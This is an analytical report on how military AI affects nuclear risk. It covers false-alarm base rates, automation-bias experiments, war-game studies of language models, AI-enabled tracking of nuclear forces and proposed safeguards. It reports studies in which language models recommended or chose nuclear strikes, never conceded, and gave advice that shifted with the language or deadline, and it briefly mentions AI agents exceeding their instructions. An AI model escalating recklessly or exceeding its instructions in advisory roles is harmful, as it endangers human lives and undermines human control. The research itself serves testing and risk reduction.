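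Having a person make the final decision does not remove errors that entered earlier. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A leader could honour that pledge and still act on a false warning. In future, errors in conventional systems may also reach nuclear systems more directly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that the Pentagon's strategy for connecting its command networks relies on AI to interpret incoming data, and that one of the strategy's five lines of work is to integrate nuclear command systems (NC3).

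### Why almost every alarm would be false

Even if a warning system is very accurate, most of its alarms will be false if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose a system examines 1,000 ambiguous events a year, such as space launches, fires and odd reflections, and mistakes 0.1% of them for attacks. Suppose also that it detects 99% of real attacks, and that the chance of a real attack in a given year is 1 in 10,000. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the true ones.

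The system will give one false alarm a year on average (1,000 × 0.001). The chance of a true alarm in any year is 0.0001 × 0.99, or 0.000099. When an alarm sounds, the probability that it is real is therefore:

0.000099 ÷ (1 + 0.000099) ≈ 1 in 10,000

If engineers cut the false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.01%, the system will give one false alarm every ten years. About one alarm in 1,000 will then be real. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% makes almost no difference.

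A warning system that correctly dismisses 99.9% of harmless events can still be wrong nearly every time it sounds an alarm, because real attacks are so rare. The operator has to make a decision only when the alarm sounds. An officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right almost every time, but would also dismiss a real attack.

A crisis makes both real attacks and false alarms more likely. Suppose an attack becomes a hundred times more likely, but ambiguous events also become ten times as common because both sides are moving their forces. The chance that an alarm is real then rises to about 1 in 1,000. Leaders would have some reason to take the alarm more seriously than in peacetime, but it would still probably be false.

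Real warnings contain more information than a yes or a no. An alarm about 500 missiles on plausible paths is more credible than an alarm about five, and Petrov relied on this difference. The calculation applies to an operator who knows only that the alarm has sounded, which is a reason to give operators the underlying data and enough time to examine it.

### Experiments on trust in machines

People may accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny, known as automation bias, or reject good advice because it came from a machine, known as algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. In Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Advising every officer to be as sceptical as Petrov would not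 have prevented that disaster.

Horowitz and Kahn studied reliance on advice among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used an aircraft's wings and tail to judge whether it belonged to their own side or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds in each of ten rounds, with parts of the aircraft hidden. In most of these rounds, an adviser then offered an identification, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether they described the adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they called it thoroughly tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was correct.

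In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the adviser was an algorithm, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate background, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding. The finding is mainly about reliance rather than error, because participants who changed an answer were often correcting a mistake.

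Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier sample who had also attended university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the algorithm's advice against what they saw, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. In a statistical model of only the trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials.

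The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested (8.5% of cases) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). The description made almost no difference to the civilians.

These results suggest that military education can reduce automation bias, but they do not prove it. The cadets were already better at the task, with 77% correct in the practice rounds against 52% for the civilians. The civilians were close to guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The difference in automation bias remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but other differences between the groups may have contributed to it. The civilians also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets.

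The experiments leave out some of the most worrying situations. Their design ruled out cases in which a person overlooks a threat because the machine gave no warning. Participants also could not grow used to a reliable system, because about half of the advice was wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Better AI could therefore make fewer errors but leave people less likely to notice the ones that remain.

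### Language models in war games

Armed forces also have access to large language models, which generate text in response to a request, as ChatGPT does. In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic and the data firm Palantir agreed to offer Anthropic's Claude models to American defence and intelligence agencies. Erskine and Miller also describe Defense Llama, which Scale AI promotes for planning military operations. Researchers have placed such models in simulated crises to learn what advice they might give.

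In an early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for invented countries. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* recounts that all five escalated, sometimes suddenly and without a clear pattern. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but most of the models occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons.

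Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a US–China war game that had no nuclear options. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with details of the scenario. The models also failed to distinguish meaningfully between kinds of opponent. Developers have long since replaced the models in both studies, so these findings are mostly of historical interest.

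Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, and their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

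At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when it was losing. The other side backed down after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to this difference.

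All-out nuclear war happened three times in the simulated games, once because a model deliberately chose it and twice because of a rule that added random accidents. Under this rule, each nuclear move had a 5–15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and the opponent could not tell that the change was unintended. In one game, GPT-5.2 chose strikes that it described as "strictly limited" to military targets, and the rule turned them into a full nuclear attack.

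The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more severe action on a turn gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a side with enough territory won. Both sides lost military forces in nuclear combat, but civilian deaths were not part of the conditions for winning. Some prompts told the attacking side that its opportunity might not come again. A model that escalated may therefore have been playing to win.

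Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, reached a less alarming result with a simpler test. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied which country the model was advising and how they framed the situation. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 responses. The models chose each response from a fixed list. In the escalation scenarios, the options ranged from taking no action to using nuclear weapons.

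Nuclear use made up less than 2% of each model's answers to the escalation questions, while nuclear threats made up 8% to 22%. The advice was also unstable. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. Consistency did not guarantee restraint, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

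The models' advice also depended on which country they were advising. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of cases for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and a good adviser might take those into account.

The fixed list of answers was also a limitation. When the researchers offered "None of the above" in a small follow-up test, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time. Scale AI also has a commercial interest in military language models, but the researchers have published the scenarios and answers for others to check.

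Even the language of the analysis can change what a model recommends. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear power whose opponent could not retaliate. In one version, the nuclear power was already winning, so a strike was unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still recommended a nuclear strike in 12 of 30 runs in English, but in none of 30 runs in Japanese.

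Touchent then kept the prompt in English but added an instruction about which language to reason in. The launch rate was 93% when the model was told to reason in English and 37% when it was told to reason in Japanese. Telling the model to write out its analysis in English had apparently more than doubled the original rate. Five of the other models recommended a launch in most runs whatever the language.

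### What simulated crises can show

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these 2026 studies, with very different results. It recommended a launch in at least 93% of runs in every version of Touchent's game. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games in Payne's tournament. In the test by Jensen and colleagues, it chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers on escalation. A game and a single answer are different units, so these percentages are only roughly comparable. Still, the range is so wide that differences in test design must account for much of it.

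None of these numbers therefore estimates how likely AI is to cause a nuclear war. The models faced no real consequences, and researchers had to decide in advance which actions were possible and what counted as winning. Human war games have similar problems, since the players know the consequences aren't real. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, so their results cannot show whether experts would have threatened nuclear use more or less often than the models.

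Simulations are more useful for finding faults in a model than for showing that it is reliable. A planning officer who asks a model a question once cannot tell that it might answer differently if asked again. If a deadline or a change of language can reverse the advice, testers should find that out before a crisis. Passing such a test would be less informative than failing it, because a model that recommends restraint in 1,000 simulated crises may still behave differently in a situation that nobody simulated.

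Studies of automation bias and studies of language models each cover only half of the problem. Few experiments have tested the most important question, which is whether a model's tendencies change the decisions that humans make. In a real government, a model would probably advise people who also had other sources, disagreed among themselves and feared the consequences. Jensen and colleagues call for studies of the model's effect on human decisions, and Kahn and colleagues similarly suggest testing experienced officers and teams.

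### Faster decisions or more time to think

Armed forces want AI largely because it is fast. According to a study that Kahn and colleagues cite, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, which combines data and identifies targets, to match the performance of a targeting unit of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. During the American and Israeli war against Iran in 2026, the US military reportedly used Maven to give senior commanders information in minutes that once took hours or days.

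SIPRI warns that military AI tools may push leaders to react faster and so increase the risk of miscalculation. A commander who expects an enemy to decide in minutes will feel pressure to do the same. This leaves less time to question a strange report, call the other capital or wait for a second source. The risk is greatest between neighbours such as India and Pakistan, whose missiles need little time to reach their targets.

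There is also a good argument that AI could give leaders more time and better information. AI does not change the roughly 30 minutes a missile takes to fly between Russia and the United States, so if software cuts the time needed to analyse a warning from six minutes to one, the president has five more minutes to think. AI might also detect preparations for war days earlier, or compare an alarm with weather data and the position of the sun, which could have helped during the 1983 false alarm. It could also reassure leaders by showing that a rival's forces were still in their barracks.

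The argument that AI gives leaders more time is most convincing for intelligence work before a crisis, when analysts have time to check what the software finds. It is weaker for combat, where armed forces have so far used much of the saved time to strike more targets. AI played a key part when the United States attacked thousands of targets in Iran within a short period. Software cannot ensure that leaders get the time it saves, so a government would need a rule, such as a minimum period for reviewing any unconfirmed warning.

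### Testing standards and independent checks

A government can reduce many of these risks without other states' agreement, and it has good reason to, because its own soldiers suffer when its systems fail. But Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that governments may resist regulating themselves for fear of falling behind rivals. They also raise the possibility that uncertainty about how new systems perform could tempt states to seek conflicts in which to test them. A shared standard could ease the fear of falling behind if each side believed that the other was also taking time to test.

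No binding international standard for testing military AI exists yet. A useful one would require developers to test a system in conditions its training data did not cover, repeat the tests after every update, and let a separate team try to deceive it. For language models, Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating each question, changing the order of the answers, and varying the country the model advises. Touchent's results suggest testing in different languages as well.

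Rivals could exchange such principles without revealing test results, but neither could easily check that the other followed them. CNAS's warning about sharing methods also applies, since a more reliable system may be a more effective weapon. The safest things to share are probably general procedures and tests of systems that warn or advise, where each side benefits if the other makes fewer mistakes.

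A second source of information can help much more than a better version of the first. In the earlier example, about one alarm in 10,000 was real. Suppose a second system with the same error rates examines the same events, and its mistakes are completely independent of the first system's. Both systems would give a false alarm for the same event about once in 1,000 years (1,000 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.001 a year). About one in 11 of the attacks reported by both would be real. With a third independent system, about 99% of the attacks reported by all three would be real.

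The gain depends on the two systems' errors being independent. If the second system repeated one in ten of the first system's false alarms, joint false alarms would occur once every ten years, and only about one joint report in 1,000 would be real. Two AI systems could easily share mistakes if their developers had used the same training data or built on the same commercial model. Agreement between them would then add little evidence, even though it would look like confirmation.

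The United States has long sought to confirm warnings of an attack with two different kinds of sensor, usually satellites that detect heat and radars that track objects. This kind of check exposed a false alarm in November 1979, when screens at the North American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers contacted the warning sites directly and learned that the satellites and radars had detected nothing. Data simulating an attack had entered the live computers. States could promise one another to keep at least one source of warning that does not depend on AI. A rival could not verify this promise, but the state making it would have little reason to break it.

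### Training operators and reviewing nuclear safeguards

Training is among the easier measures to discuss with a rival because it reveals little about weapons. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, already calls for states to train personnel to reduce automation bias. A May 2025 draft from the UN-sponsored talks on autonomous weapons included a similar provision.

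The quality of the training matters a great deal. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a moderate background in AI relied on the algorithm most, so a short introductory course might produce confidence without judgement. The cadets' results suggest that training people to resist bad advice does not teach them to accept good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that the best designs make users engage critically and verify outputs. An exercise could do this by giving officers false recommendations without warning, followed by a review of who accepted them and why.

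Training cannot correct bad orders. If a commander's procedures require soldiers to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies, a soldier who follows them may have no automation bias. Leaving Patriot batteries on automatic settings was an organizational problem of this kind. An outside review is more likely to find such problems than a test of individual operators.

In a nuclear fail-safe review, a government asks experts to look for ways in which accidents, false warnings or unauthorized acts could lead to nuclear use. The United States conducted one between 1990 and 1992 under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. In December 2021 Congress passed a law requiring another. To address AI adequately, a review would have to cover conventional intelligence tools as well as nuclear command, control and communications. It would also need to consider AI agents that exceed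 their instructions.

Each nuclear-armed state could carry out a review alone and keep the findings secret. It could then tell the others that the review had taken place, who had led it and which types of risk it had covered. This would offer limited reassurance, since outsiders could not judge the quality of the review. But it would require no negotiation over weapons, and fixing any problem the review found would make the other states safer too.

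### The precedent of permissive action links

Rivals have shared ideas about nuclear safety before. A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the correct code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces. Some of the weapons were on allied bases with only a few American guards. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in a public speech, and American officials hoped that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar.

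The United States had a selfish reason to be open, because a rogue Soviet officer with a working bomb would have endangered Americans as much as Russians. The Soviet Union introduced its own technical controls, although it is hard to say how much American openness contributed. In 1971 the two governments agreed that each would maintain and improve its arrangements against the accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, using methods of its own choosing.

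A safeguard works only if the people who use the weapon accept it. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, wrote that the Air Force had set the unlocking codes for its Minuteman missiles to all zeros so that the locks could not delay a launch. The Air Force has disputed this. Commanders who value speed could similarly undermine a mandatory check on an AI system by approving every warning automatically.

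Permissive action links were also easier to share than most AI safeguards would be. These locks do not make a bomb more powerful or a missile more accurate, so helping a rival build them carried little military risk. Sharing methods for making AI reliable would carry more risk, and details of how a system detects a false target could even show an enemy how to imitate a real one.

The best safeguards to share are therefore those most like a lock. One state could explain that its warning software must refer a case to human analysts when the data look unlike anything in its training. The state could also describe how it stops unauthorized people from changing a model, or which kinds of evidence must agree before an alarm reaches the head of government. A rival could adopt any of these rules without learning the software's error rates, and none would help the rival hit a target.

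## Threats to nuclear retaliation and pressure to race

AI that works as intended can be as dangerous in a crisis as AI that fails. If one country's AI becomes very good at finding hidden missiles and submarines, a rival may doubt that its own nuclear forces would survive an attack.

Such doubts matter because nuclear deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Counterforce is the targeting of an adversary's military forces, including its nuclear forces. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* explains that a disarming counterforce strike has been nearly impossible because an attacker does not know where all the enemy's mobile launchers and submarines are, and lacks missiles fast and precise enough to destroy silos before the enemy launches from them. AI could help an attacker most by finding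 the hidden launchers and submarines.

### From better tracking to early use

Satellite cameras see the ground only in daylight and clear weather, which over land means about 30% of the time. Radar works at night and through cloud, but radar satellites used to be very expensive. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 radar satellites able to track mobile missile launchers would cost $33–46 billion to design and build. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, report that the Finnish company ICEYE now builds small radar satellites for $5–10 million each. Each surveys roughly a hundredth of the area that one of the larger satellites would, but hundreds or thousands of them could watch the earth's surface continuously. No human staff could examine that many images, so an attacker would depend on software to pick out the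 launchers.

An attacker might not need to track launchers on the move, because countries often keep mobile missiles and submarines at their bases until a crisis. A rival that can see preparations to send them out may be tempted to strike before they leave, so a step meant to protect these forces could provoke an attack.

A government that fears such a strike can build more weapons or different ones. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) notes that Pakistan has worked on missiles with several warheads, partly in response to Indian missile defences that use AI. SIPRI thinks that worries about advanced American conventional weapons probably contributed to China's nuclear build-up. In 2024 a paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, argued for missiles on trucks in case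 AI and better sensors exposed American submarines.

A quicker response is to put forces on higher alert or to adopt launch on warning. Under launch on warning, a country fires its missiles after its sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. This keeps the missiles from being destroyed in their silos, but leaders have only minutes to decide and must rely on warnings that are much more likely to be false than true. The United States and Russia have this option. The US government believes China may be moving towards it, and in 2020 a retired colonel from China's missile force wrote that the country could already retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed. Su and colleagues write that nobody has yet directly linked AI to the early-warning systems behind these postures, so its influence on the postures is still mostly a forecast.

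Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, urges nuclear powers to move away from prompt retaliation. Defenders of launch on warning reply that an enemy has less reason to attack silos that may be empty when its warheads arrive. That is reasonable, but a country with submarines safely at sea can retaliate without hurrying. Leaders will find it harder to give up launch on warning if they stop believing that their submarines are safe.

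The last step is using nuclear weapons early. Suppose that a leader cares only about limiting damage to the country, and that striking first would still bring retaliation 90% as destructive as an enemy first strike. Striking first then reduces the expected damage only if the enemy is more than 90% likely to be about to attack. If better tracking let a first strike destroy most of the enemy's weapons and cut the retaliation to 40%, the threshold would also fall to 40%. Real leaders would have many other reasons to hold back. But the enemy's leader can do the same calculation, which gives each side more reason to expect an attack from the other.

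### Attacks that look like preparation for nuclear war

Because nuclear and conventional forces are often entangled, an attacker may damage nuclear forces while trying to win a conventional war. In a war over Taiwan, the United States would want to destroy the Chinese regional missiles that threatened its ships and bases. Some of these missiles can carry nuclear warheads, and Fetter and Sankaran warn that Beijing might see the strikes as the start of a disarming attack. China might want to blind American early-warning satellites because they also support missile defences in the region, but Washington could conclude that China was hiding a nuclear launch.

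A similar problem arose in May 2025, when India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan. Su and colleagues describe the missiles as having AI-based guidance and target recognition. One strike hit the Nur Khan air base, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Pakistani officials have an interest in stressing how dangerous the strike was, but even several minutes would have been very little time.

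Cyber operations are even harder to interpret. Software planted to read messages on a command network may look much like software for disabling the network. A government that finds spying software during a crisis may mistake it for preparation for an attack. AI could make such discoveries more common by helping intruders find weaknesses faster. Intruders may also not know that a network used for conventional forces also carries nuclear orders.

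### Operation Spider Web

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases, including one in Siberia more than 4,000 kilometres from the front. Its security service had smuggled 117 small drones into Russia and hidden them in wooden cabins on trucks. The trucks parked near the bases, the cabin roofs opened by remote control, and the drones flew out. According to Wan, each drone reportedly cost a few thousand dollars at most. Ukraine put the damage at $7 billion.

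AI may have helped some drones reach their targets, but the plan probably depended more on the trucks than on the software. Su and colleagues cite a report that Ukraine trained the software to recognize Soviet-built bombers using aircraft at an aviation museum. Human pilots controlled the drones through mobile phone networks. Ukraine's security service said that when a drone lost its signal, AI took over along a planned route.

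Estimates of the losses vary. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials thought about 20 were hit and about 10 destroyed. Wan's figure of 10 to 13 nuclear-capable bombers comes from the Russian news site Pravda.ru.

Russia had revised its nuclear doctrine only seven months earlier. The new text gave more weight to attacks from the air, explicitly including drones, and covered aggression by a non-nuclear state backed by a nuclear one. Even so, officials did not join the calls for nuclear retaliation, and Russia responded with conventional weapons. On the night of 5–6 June, it launched more than 400 drones and about 45 missiles at Ukraine. Russia's defence ministry described the attack as a response to "terrorist acts".

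Russia's restraint suggests that damaging part of a nuclear force does not automatically lead to nuclear war, even when a published doctrine seems to allow a nuclear response. But Russia still had its silos, mobile launchers and submarines, so it had no reason to fear losing the ability to retaliate. A country with only a few nuclear bombers might have reacted differently. Russia might have too if the drones had destroyed its early-warning radars during a war with NATO.

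The operation also showed how much a third party can affect relations between nuclear powers. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and reportedly did not tell Washington about the attack in advance, but Moscow still had to consider whether the West had helped. A Russian–American promise to leave each other's nuclear forces alone would not have bound Ukraine, which could hardly have agreed to spare aircraft that were bombing its cities. Su and colleagues expect other countries without nuclear weapons to seek similar abilities. If Japan lost confidence in American protection, they write, it might want ways to disrupt an enemy's nuclear command systems.

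### How vulnerable nuclear forces really are

In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press argued that new technology was making nuclear arsenals harder to hide and protect. They concluded that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) also warned that new sensors and data analysis could expose mobile missiles and submarines, leaving states unable to guarantee a nuclear response. As remedies, it considered better defences, stronger deterrence, and negotiations to keep retaliatory forces viable.

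Glaser (2025), in *The End of MAD?*, takes the opposite view. MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, in which neither side can avoid devastating retaliation. Tens of nuclear weapons, or the low hundreds, could destroy a society, so a large arsenal would still deter an attack even if only a small fraction of it survived. Glaser's article introduces studies of mobile missiles, submarines, command systems and missile defence. Overall, they suggest that America's chances of protecting itself by destroying a major rival's forces are "poor and declining".

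Much of this case depends on the cost of hiding compared with the cost of searching. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean while staying in range of Russia. A hypothetical drone with a magnetic sensor that could detect a submarine 5 kilometres away, a range far beyond that of today's equipment, would sweep a strip 10 kilometres wide. Flying at 120 kilometres an hour, it would cover 28,800 square kilometres a day. Searching the whole patrol area once a day would take more than 10,000 such drones in the air at all times, and better software would not shrink that area. A narrow passage such as the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines, is much easier to watch.

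Mobile missiles on land are easier to see but can hide among other vehicles. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and 100 million other vehicles. If software mistook only 0.01% of the other vehicles for launchers, it would report 10,000 false targets, or 100 for every real one. The Soviet Union once worked on a missile launcher that looked like an ordinary articulated lorry. Defenders can also buy decoys, and can keep some of their tricks hidden in peacetime so that an attacker can't train its software on them.

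Some of the evidence about software predates large improvements in AI. In a US Air Force test reported in 2021, a target-recognition program was right about 25% of the time when the viewing angle changed, although it estimated its success rate at 90%. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* argues that AI could speed up weapons research enough to make a disarming strike practical. This is the best challenge to Glaser's case, because today's prices would then be a poor guide to future ones. But AI would also help defenders design decoys and find weaknesses in their own networks. *Variable MADness* quotes Glaser's view that "economically and technically capable superpowers" can offset expensive offensive weapons with modest spending on retaliation. That assumption would fail if one side fell far behind in AI and could not catch up in time.

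A smaller nuclear force is easier to destroy completely. If an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each launcher, independent of the others, the chance of destroying all of them is 60% for a force of 10 (0.95¹⁰) but only 0.6% for a force of 100 (0.95¹⁰⁰). On average, five of the 100 launchers would survive. SIPRI names India, North Korea and Pakistan among the countries whose smaller, less varied forces may become more vulnerable. Even against these forces, an attacker would need a great many weapons to hit dispersed and hardened targets at once.

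China is harder to classify. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* argues that its new silos leave its forces more vulnerable in the near term than a count of weapons suggests. The article points to Ukraine's Operation Spider Web and to Israel's June 2025 campaign against Iran, which combined intelligence, covert operations and air power to limit Iran's ability to retaliate with ballistic missiles. Iran's missiles were not nuclear, but Chinese planners could draw lessons from how Israel found and destroyed them.

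The calculation for 100 launchers also assumes that no single failure can disable all of them, but a successful cyberattack on nuclear command systems (NC3) might. In the 1990s the Pentagon found an electronic back door through which an intruder could have sent launch orders to American submarines. But nobody can reliably test a cyberattack on a rival's real systems in peacetime, so Fetter and Sankaran doubt that cyber weapons would persuade a leader to start a nuclear war, although a leader who had already decided to strike might also use them.

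### Why perception can matter more

A strike's success depends on how vulnerable the target's forces actually are, but the target's government decides whether to raise alert levels or build more missiles based on how vulnerable it believes they are. As in the submarine example, a government that cannot judge a rival's software may prepare for the worst. Its fears may be rational. For example, Lieber and Press have openly recommended better American counterforce weapons, and a Chinese planner may give more weight to that advice than to Glaser's reassuring analysis.

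An attacker can also be wrong about whether a disarming strike would work. If a program is right a quarter of the time but has a stated success rate of 90%, commanders relying on it could expect success from a strike that would fail disastrously. SIPRI similarly warns that AI may embolden states to attack an adversary's nuclear capabilities. A rival might also exploit fear, for example by disabling one part of a missile defence system and threatening, perhaps falsely, to disable nuclear weapons next.

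In risk-reduction talks, perceptions probably deserve more attention than the technical balance, because talks may correct an exaggerated fear or an attacker's overconfidence but cannot make a submarine quieter. A state whose force really is vulnerable will need decoys, more launchers or better communications, and reassurance cannot replace them. Some of these improvements come from the same technologies that cause the fear. For example, hundreds of small satellites are harder to destroy than a few large ones, so they could make early warning and communication with nuclear forces more secure.

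### The pressure to race

Each side's precautions can look like threats to the other. If one country improves its tracking software to find conventional missiles, its rival may add nuclear launchers in case the software can find those too. The first country may then want better tracking because there are more launchers to find. Secrecy speeds this up because each government plans against what the other might have.

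The United States now faces two major nuclear rivals, Russia and China. Fetter and Sankaran think it may look for technology that lets it deter both without enlarging its arsenal. Washington could see this as a moderate choice, but Russia and China would probably see a threat to their own ability to retaliate. In a 2022 joint statement, they had already denounced American missile defences and precise non-nuclear weapons designed for "disarming strikes".

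Racing also encourages governments to field systems before testing them properly. Suppose a government thinks skipping a year of tests adds a 2% chance of a disastrous accident, while waiting creates a 5% chance that its rival gains a decisive lead. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will skip the tests. If its rival reasons the same way, both accept the added risk of an accident and neither gets ahead. If each could trust the other to wait, both would do better by testing.

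Real conditions often expose faults that developers did not expect. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi missiles broke up as they fell, and the debris confused the American Patriot defence system. Engineers had to make 11 software changes between attacks before the system could cope. There would be no time to make such changes during a nuclear strike.

Governments may overestimate what they gain by hurrying. Fetter and Sankaran think no technologically advanced power is likely to keep an advantage for long, since its rivals will copy the technology or find a way around it. But even a rival's temporary lead can frighten a government that expects a crisis soon. Kimball writes that the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces are racing to bring AI into conventional and nuclear command systems to gain what the Pentagon calls a "decision advantage".

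### Putting nuclear command off limits

States could promise not to attack each other's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) with cyber or AI-enabled weapons. The idea is appealing because a leader who cannot see or communicate may assume the worst, and nobody benefits from an enemy losing control of its nuclear weapons. Wan records that Russia and the United States held initial discussions in 2021 on declaring NC3 off limits to cyber operations. The United States suspended its strategic talks with Russia after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

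The main reason a state might refuse such a promise is that these networks are valuable targets. A country facing a nuclear attack would want to stop the missiles before launch, and the United States has studied using AI to find North Korean missiles in time to do so. Spies also want access to command networks to learn whether an attack is coming. The promise could ban disruption and allow spying, but a state that found an intruder in its network might not be able to tell whether the intruder was there to spy or to disrupt.

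Entanglement is another obstacle. If a satellite serves both nuclear command and conventional missile defence, declaring it off limits also protects the missile defence. China might therefore see an American proposal to do so as an attempt to shield useful military equipment. The two sides also define NC3 differently. According to Su and colleagues, the Chinese definition mainly covers software and technical command systems, while the American definition covers a much wider set of infrastructure.

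States could agree more easily on a short list of protected functions or places than on a promise about all of NC3. One existing proposal would create keep-out zones around important high-altitude satellites. Other states could see a spacecraft enter such a zone, whereas an intrusion into a computer network might stay hidden for years. Armed forces would still resist losing the freedom to approach a rival's satellites. On the ground, Su and colleagues suggest steps to prevent drone attacks on nuclear infrastructure. Ukraine's Spider Web attack shows that such steps would also have to involve countries without nuclear weapons.

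### Separating or marking nuclear systems

If nuclear and conventional forces used different bases, missiles and satellites, a conventional attack would be less likely to hit a nuclear system by accident. Where full separation is impossible, visible markings could help. *Paint the B-52s Brightly*, an article by Parthemore and Dill that SIPRI cites, calls for less confusion between nuclear and conventional weapons. As a partial precedent, the United States converted some B-52 bombers to conventional use only under New START, but Russia complained that it could not confirm the changes were permanent.

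Separating nuclear from conventional forces is expensive, since a country may have to buy two satellite networks instead of one. It also removes an ambiguity that can protect a country's missiles, because an enemy may hesitate to attack one that might be nuclear. Russia would have had to keep its nuclear-capable bombers out of the war in Ukraine to separate them clearly from conventional forces.

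Better AI makes marking even less attractive. A launcher survives by blending in with its surroundings, as the Soviet lorry would have done, and a clear marking would help an enemy's software find it. Marking is therefore a poor choice for mobile launchers and submarines, but it suits things that a rival can already locate, such as large satellites, fixed command centres and bombers at known bases.

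### Restraint in tracking submarines

Rivals could also agree not to follow each other's missile submarines, or to leave certain waters free of tracking. In December 2023 Australia, Britain and the United States tested using AI to process sonar data as a way to track Chinese submarines. Rules for close encounters under water would reduce the risk of collisions, but an agreement to limit tracking would mainly serve to reassure each side that it could still retaliate.

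Navies have a strong reason to refuse limits on tracking nuclear-armed submarines, because they often need to follow a submarine to find out which kind it is. The navy with the better sensors would give up more than its rival. It could also cheat without being noticed, because a submarine's crew may never know that someone is listening.

If Glaser is right, the United States would give up less by holding back than it seems, because tracking a few Chinese submarines would not save it from devastating retaliation and could encourage China to build more missiles or launch them sooner. A government that agreed with Lieber and Press would see the same tracking as valuable protection. The two countries might at least agree to keep large fleets of tracking drones out of a few patrol areas, where ships and aircraft could check for the drones. These areas would have to be very large, because naming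 them would reveal roughly where the submarines were.

### Talking about what each side fears

Before negotiating limits, governments could tell each other which capabilities alarm them. Su and colleagues propose that nuclear-armed states identify the specific features of AI systems they find destabilizing. A state might not mind software that counts ships in port but be deeply worried by software that tracks mobile launchers and sends their positions directly to missile crews. Wan suggests that states also discuss which systems they value most and which actions they consider especially escalatory, starting with friendly countries and moving on to rivals when relations improve.

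One objection is that naming a fear may reveal a weakness. If China said it feared one kind of sensor most, the United States might buy more of those sensors. A state could also exaggerate its fears to talk a rival out of a useful weapon. Officials will therefore probably prefer vague statements about "stability", which are safe but give the other side very little information.

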